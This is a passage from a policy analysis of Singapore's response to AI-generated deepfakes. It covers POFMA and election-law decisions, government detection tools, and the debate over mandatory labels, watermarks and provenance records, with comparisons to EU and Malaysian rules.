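MDDI also didn't discuss POFMA's power to stop fake or coordinated accounts from reaching users in Singapore. Three days earlier, MDDI (2026) had told the MP Choo Pei Ling that the Act could be used to "counteract coordinated inauthentic behaviour". On POFMA, Fadli had asked only about corrections, so the answer didn't strictly need to cover this power. He had also asked whether the government would investigate the source of the videos. The government promised to work with platforms to "review and investigate these videos",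 but didn't explicitly promise to find out who made them.

On 23 March the POFMA Office issued a Correction Direction to The Online Citizen, a news site critical of the government, and required it to publish the notice in The Straits Times as well. When Fadli asked why, MDDI (2026) replied on 8 April that the site and its affiliated pages had received 25 Correction Directions in six years. It added that falsehoods can influence even people who never saw the original, a point that also applies to rumours of a prime minister's fall.

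The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* argued that ministers had presented POFMA in 2019 as a defence against bots and foreign networks, but had mostly used it against politicians, independent media and activists. The site has an obvious stake in this argument, though its count of 89 cases and 143 Correction Directions comes from official data. Part of the explanation for this pattern may be that a known publisher with regular readers can carry a correction, while an anonymous channel can open another account.

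### Obvious to whom?

Sylvia Lim, another Workers' Party MP, asked whether the government tests deepfakes of office-holders on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are too obviously fabricated to need a POFMA order. She also asked how much public confusion would trigger action under OCHA.

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information set out the legal conditions for using each Act in a written reply on 6 May. It said that it weighed a range of factors and that no single factor decided a case. It recognised that some people are less confident at telling fact from falsehood online, and pointed to IMDA's digital skills materials and to workshops on generative AI for seniors.

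The ministry did not say whether it had tested anything. It probably had not, since it would have had good reason to mention a test. A test would not be difficult. Researchers could show a sample of the videos to a few hundred older Mandarin speakers and ask what they believed afterwards.

The ministry didn't name a threshold of confusion either. The conditions it listed imply that OCHA doesn't have one, because officers must suspect a link to a crime no matter how many people a video fools. A sentence saying so would have made clear to Lim that a purely political hoax usually falls outside OCHA, which leaves the decision to a minister under POFMA.

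Similar campaigns continued. In July, CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reported about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia. Two weeks later, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) covered videos that do fit the definition of a deepfake, since they show Alibaba's founder saying things he did not say.

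Wong said on 8 June that Singapore would act when content crosses the line, according to Ng (2026), in *PM Wong on population, AI-enabled disinformation*. The government blocked 14 posts that suggested Indians were overrunning Singapore. The posts were mostly in Chinese, probably came from a platform based in China, and relied on selected images of crowds in places such as Little India. Neo Kok Beng, a nominated MP, asked on 7 July whether POFMA and the law on foreign interference were too reactive. Goh Pei Ming replied that the government could also go "upstream", and stressed that the posts were foreign and attacked Singapore's multiracial foundations, as Hamzah (2026) reported in *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space*. In deciding that these posts crossed the line, the government seems to have given more weight to racial division than to the number of posts or the use of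 AI.

### How officials decide that a video is fake

The government didn't need a deepfake detector to check the stories that Prime Minister Wong had resigned, because it already knew whether he had. Detection matters more when people dispute whether someone really said what a recording shows them saying.

He Ting Ru asked in August 2024 how accurate the government's detectors were, how the government would tell harmful deepfakes from satire, and what would happen if it wrongly identified a video as fake. MDDI (2024) replied that it had commercial tools, tools of its own and tools developed with researchers. It would not publish their accuracy, because it constantly updates the tools and malicious actors might exploit the information. It said satire and parody would not justify action under POFMA "unless they contain falsehoods that harm public interest", and that anyone who disagreed with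 a POFMA direction could appeal in court.

By 2026 the government's tools included INDEPTH, which its technology agency, GovTech, developed with MDDI. Public officers use it to check audio, images and video for signs of manipulation, such as inconsistencies between pixels, according to GovTech's *Deepfakes and the Crisis of Credibility* (2026). Lim asked what accuracy benchmarks or liability rules INDEPTH would have to meet before the public could use it. MDDI (2026) answered on 6 May that the tool was only for government agencies and that revealing its capabilities was not in the public interest.

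Disclosing which manipulations INDEPTH misses would be a security risk, because scammers could concentrate on those. An overall error rate, with a date and a description of the test, would reveal much less. GovTech already publishes a similar figure for SATIS, the system it built with the police to find scam websites. It says SATIS has a precision of over 90%, meaning that over 90% of the sites it flags really are scams. The equivalent figure for INDEPTH would show how often it wrongly calls a video fake, which was He Ting Ru's concern, without showing which fakes it misses.

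Lim also asked whether the ScamShield app would give people real-time risk scores for suspicious media. MDDI said there were "no plans at this juncture". Users can already check and report suspicious calls, messages and links in the app, including ones that may involve deepfakes. The ministry didn't explain its caution, but it is defensible, because scammers could run each fake through a public checker until one passed, and a low risk score might persuade a victim to trust a fake.

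### The ban during elections

Election law gives ministers much less room for judgement. MDDI argued in *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* that POFMA could deal with individual falsehoods but that deepfakes of candidates needed "targeted levers". Parliament debated the Bill in October 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024) entered into force*.

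The Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) makes it an offence to publish online election advertising that uses digitally created or altered content to show a candidate saying or doing something they did not. The content must be realistic enough that "some members of the general public" would reasonably believe it. The ban covers flattering fakes and convincing edits made without AI. It runs from the writ of election to the close of polling and exempts private messages and news from authorised agencies. Teo said that unrealistic memes would not be covered.

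Candidates report fakes to the Returning Officer, the official who runs the election, and declare that they didn't say or do what the content shows. Officials combine this declaration with a technical check. GovTech said INDEPTH supported this work at the 2025 general election. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration can lose their seat. The Returning Officer can order platforms to remove or block the content, and a social media company that disobeys can be fined up to S$1 million.

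The general election on 3 May 2025 was an early test of the ban. The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025) relayed a CNA report that found 11 potentially problematic videos, seven of them featuring Wong, before the vote.

The election ban applies a far stricter test than the one MDDI used in March 2026. A fake is covered if some people would reasonably believe it, whereas for the videos about Wong the ministry relied on what would be clear to Singaporeans in general. The ban could not have applied to those videos, because there was no election in January 2026 and Wong was not a candidate. Even during a campaign, it would not cover a video in which a narrator merely announces his downfall over old footage. Such a video would again fall under POFMA, though during an election an appointed "Alternate Authority" decides in place of the minister.

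## Whether labels, watermarks and provenance records should be mandatory

Takedowns and corrections begin once a fake is online. Several MPs have asked whether companies should have to mark AI-generated content when they make or publish it. In November 2025 the government said it had no plans to require this for product images. It is still deciding about other content, and has not told Parliament when it will decide or what would persuade it to require marking.

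### How the three measures work

A label is a notice that people can see or hear without special software, such as a caption, a badge in an app or a spoken announcement. Either the person posting the content or the platform can add it.

The company that runs an AI tool adds the watermark. In an image or video, the tool changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that viewers don't notice but a matching detector can find. In text, it uses certain words more often, so that a long enough passage shows a statistical pattern. One company's detector generally can't read another's watermark, so a platform that wants to check everything its users upload needs many detectors, or a method that the AI companies share.

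A provenance record is data attached to a file. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A camera, AI tool or editing program records what it did to the file and signs the entry cryptographically, so anyone with compatible software can check whether someone has tampered with it. Platforms can show users a "cr" symbol that links to the details, according to RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content*. Adobe, LinkedIn and Meta are among the companies adopting such standards.

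| Measure | The platform re-encodes the file | Someone takes a screenshot | Someone deletes the attached data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label printed into the picture | Stays | Stays unless cropped out | Stays |
| Label the platform shows beside the post | Stays on that platform only | Lost unless it is in the shot | Usually stays on that platform |
| Watermark | Survives if robust enough | Survives if robust enough | Stays |
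| Provenance record | Often lost | Lost | Lost |

A missing watermark or record does not show that a video is genuine, because most genuine videos have neither.

### What ministers told MPs

The trade ministry gave the clearest answer. Charlene Chen, an MP, asked whether new labelling standards would help consumers, including seniors, identify AI-generated images of products and services. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong, who is also the trade minister, replied on 6 November 2025 that there were "currently no plans" for such rules (Gan, 2025, *Written reply to PQ on Introducing Clear Disclosure Requirements or Labelling Standards*). His reason was that the Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act already covers misleading claims about products, whether or not a business used AI to make them.

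That reasoning works for an ordinary shop but less well for an anonymous seller overseas. A shop's misleading picture of a sofa breaks the law whether it came from an AI tool or Photoshop, and the customer knows whom to complain about.

MDDI has been less definite. After Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would mandate content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools. In a written answer on 25 February 2026, MDDI (2026) said that testing standards and technical solutions for AI risks were "still developing", and that it would update its policies as they matured. It did not mention watermarks. Cai also asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with its Model AI Governance Framework. MDDI described the framework as a guideline and did not mention audits.

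Rachel Ong referred to the ministry's phrase about developing standards and asked whether it was at least studying watermarks and provenance. On 7 July, MDDI (2026) replied that it was tracking both and engaging with bodies such as C2PA, which has more than 6,000 members. The ministry said it would "assess their applicability in the Singapore context", including any measures that work across platforms.

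Ong also asked whether the authorities could make platforms preserve and disclose metadata that identifies whoever first uploaded a file. MDDI said when there is evidence of a crime, the police can require platforms to disclose such data "where available". It did not say whether platforms could be made to preserve the data, although the police can't obtain data that a platform has already deleted.

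Alex Yeo then asked about a labelling rule similar to Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. On 5 August, MDDI (2026) said it would monitor how other countries handle labels. It would also track the maturity of technical standards, such as watermarking and provenance, and "assess if they should be mandated".

The three MDDI replies became more specific but did not clearly move towards a mandate. By July the ministry named watermarks and provenance, and by August it named labels and accepted that a mandate was possible. But in February it had promised to update its policies, which is arguably a firmer commitment than assessing whether to do so. Throughout, the ministry said the technology had to mature first, but it never defined "mature" or set a date for a decision. The August promise to assess a mandate also seems to cover only the technical standards. On visible labels, the ministry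 promised only to watch other countries.

MDDI (2026) came closest to giving criteria on 8 September, in a reply to Cassandra Lee about the voluntary guidelines for chatbots. It said it would consider how a technology is deployed, what harms may arise and how well existing measures work. It is hard to judge how well measures work against deepfake scams because the police do not count these scams.

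### What companies must do now

IMDA's Codes of Practice for Online Safety are binding and cover harmful content made with AI, but MDDI did not tell Yeo that they require labels. The codes apply to harmful videos whether or not they are labelled, and a harmless video doesn't need a label to comply.

The codes also do not cover a company that only makes a video generator. MPs complained in September that the safeguards apply only to designated social media services and app stores. The government was considering extending them to gaming platforms and chatbots, according to CNA's *Singapore government strengthening measures to protect youths online and offline* (2026).

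The measures aimed at AI developers are voluntary. They include the Model AI Governance Framework, a set of testing tools called AI Verify, and the chatbot guidelines that Josephine Teo launched in July 2026. The guidelines encourage companies to publish an "info card" for each chatbot, which Teo compared to a medicine label. The card covers the chatbot's capabilities and limits, its safety practices, its use of data and ways to report problems, according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026). It could help someone choose a chatbot, but it does not help someone who receives a fake video, because it is not attached to the content the tool produces.

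The government once had a firmer plan. During the debate on the election deepfake bill in October 2024, Teo announced a new code of practice under POFMA that would require major social media services to counter the abuse of digitally manipulated content at all times, not only during elections. The services would need systems to make such content more transparent, "such as through labelling". Teo intended to finalise the code in 2025.

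In March 2026 the POFMA Office's *Codes of Practice* page listed three codes, the same number as when Teo spoke. They cover credible sources, political advertising and the abuse of online accounts. MDDI did not mention the planned code in its August reply, although Yeo had asked about this kind of rule. The government may have postponed the code or dropped it. Either way, its position has softened since 2024, when it intended to make platforms deal with the transparency of manipulated content. In 2026 it told Yeo that it was watching what other countries do about labels.

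### The rules in Europe and Malaysia

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives different duties to the companies that provide AI tools and to those that use them. Providers must ensure that the audio, images, video and text their tools generate carry machine-readable marks. Users, which the Act calls deployers, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They need not disclose the text if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, as IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains.

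These duties began on 2 August 2026, but tools already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). A ban on AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent also began on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), with a maximum fine more than twice as high.

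The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law does not prescribe a particular watermark. Companies can sign the voluntary code, published in June, to show that they comply. Signatories' marks must withstand screenshots and deliberate attempts at removal, and their terms of use must forbid tampering, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. The code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata in uploaded files.

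Malaysia has made platforms responsible for labelling. In July 2025 its communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, was considering compulsory labels, according to The Star's *Govt considering mandatory 'AI generated' label under Online Safety Act, says Fahmi* (2025). A Risk Mitigation Code has required them since 1 June 2026. Licensed platforms must put prominent labels or markings on generated or manipulated images that closely resemble real people or places, according to Skrine's *Online Safety Act 2025*. A platform can use another method if it convinces the regulator that this would reduce the risk more. Platforms that break the code face a penalty of up to RM10 million, according to Rahmat Lim's *MCMC issues Risk Mitigation Code and Child Protection Code* (2026).

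A separate Malaysian bill on AI governance would cover developers. Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo told Parliament in June that it would control deepfakes "from the start" through transparency, risk assessment and clear accountability, and the government expects to introduce it in early 2027, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). It is unclear whether those measures would require developers to watermark anything.

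Not every country has made these measures mandatory. Australia's government guidance on labels, watermarks and metadata, *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2025), is voluntary. Singapore may soon coordinate more closely with its neighbours. The Star's *Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia to discuss joint action against harmful online content* (2026) reports that Fahmi expects to meet his counterparts from Singapore and Indonesia in mid-December to discuss platforms' failure to act against harmful content.

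### The argument for waiting

MDDI has good reasons to be careful about prescribing a technology. A rule that named one watermarking method could be out of date within a year. AI companies are also more likely to build a good marking system for the whole EU than a separate one for Singapore, so a local standard that differed from the European one might add cost but little protection.

Singapore cannot learn much from Europe yet either. Poland's AI office, the first national enforcement body to start work in the EU, opened on 28 October 2026. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported that the EU was still working on common technical standards for the marks when the marking duty reached existing tools in December. In a year MDDI should be able to see how many companies comply and how often the marks fail.

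But the EU has also shown that a government can impose a duty before the standards are finished. Its law sets the result companies must achieve and lets them choose the method. Singapore's anti-scam codes work in much the same way, so its regulators would be familiar with this approach.

The immaturity of watermarking is also a poor reason to delay visible labels, because a caption doesn't need a technical standard. Platforms do need some way to recognise unlabelled fakes, but Malaysia's code leaves them to find one.

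The biggest weakness is that the wait has no end point. Video generators and standards will both keep changing, so MDDI could truthfully give its February answer again in 2030. It could fix this by setting a date to review the results and publishing a threshold, such as the share of marked videos that a detector must still recognise after someone edits and uploads them to the main platforms. So far it has given MPs no such figure.

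MDDI could adopt a narrower rule sooner, requiring designated platforms to preserve any provenance record in an uploaded file and to show a label whenever they find a record or watermark they can read. Singapore wouldn't have to choose a technology. The rule would use the marks that AI companies now have to add for Europe, provided the companies don't restrict them to European users. It would also go further than the EU's code, which makes preservation voluntary for platforms.

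### Would fraudsters be caught?

In 2025, Fahmi argued for compulsory labels on the grounds that people misuse AI for scams, defamation and impersonation, and said platforms must be "proactive" in labelling the results. The objection that fraudsters will not label their own fraud holds for any rule that relies on the uploader's honesty, including the EU's duty to disclose deepfakes.

That argument is less convincing against a duty on the makers of AI tools, because the tool adds the watermark without the fraudster's cooperation. The fraudster then has to remove it or find a tool that doesn't add one, such as a model that runs on their own computer with watermarking switched off. Some won't bother. The people who produced hundreds of cheap videos about Lawrence Wong, for example, might not have checked each one for hidden marks.

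Professional scammers would probably remove watermarks, and doing so can be easy. Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). A free tool for stripping the watermark appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within 24 hours, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?*. The consultancy added that ordinary editing can typically disrupt the mark enough to avoid detection.

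This is only weak evidence about deepfakes, because text is an especially difficult case. Rewording a passage replaces the words that carry the signal, while a video has far more room to hide one. But once one person writes a good removal tool for video, every scam syndicate can use it.

A more worrying objection is that labels could make some frauds more convincing. If honest companies label their AI-generated videos, people may come to assume that a video without a label is real, which would help fraudsters who evade the rule. How much this matters depends on how many fakes get through and whether people make that assumption. MDDI has not raised this problem in its replies, although it is a better argument for caution than the state of technical standards.

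Labels alone also do little to show whether content is accurate. An AI-generated video may be accurate, and a misleading clip cut from real footage would not need an AI label. The case for a mandate is therefore stronger for ordinary content, where the publisher is honest or at least identifiable and the audience wants to know how the content was made.

### The fake investment advertisement

Suppose the scammer from the earlier example makes the fake minister with a commercial video generator, edits the video and uploads it to Facebook as an advertisement.

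A rule that made advertisers label AI content would do nothing against scam ads, since scammers would ignore it. A rule like Malaysia's would make Facebook add the label, but Facebook would first have to recognise the fake. If it can tell that a video of a minister recommending an investment is fake, it should reject the ad rather than label it.

The watermark is more promising because Meta could check for it before anyone sees the ad. Many honest advertisers use AI, so a watermark alone would not justify rejecting an ad. If a watermarked video also matched a minister's face, Meta would have a very good reason to hold the ad until a person had reviewed it. The check fails if the scammer has removed the watermark, or if Meta has no detector for the AI generator that made the video.

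The provenance record would probably be gone by the time the scammer uploaded the edited video. The ad would then look like most others, which have no record either. Provenance could be more useful for genuine videos. If the government signed everything it published and Facebook displayed the signature, viewers who already had doubts could notice that the scam video lacked one, but they are not the people most likely to send money.

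The police can already order the ad's removal without proof of AI, and labels, watermarks and provenance records would not identify who bought it. Fahmi has told Malaysia's upper house that most deepfakes appear to spread as paid advertising, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Malaysia tightens grip on deepfakes with social media enforcement*. Malaysia's code requires both labels and identity checks on advertisers. If most deepfakes in Singapore also spread as paid ads, Facebook's coming identity checks on advertisers will probably stop more of these ads than labels would.
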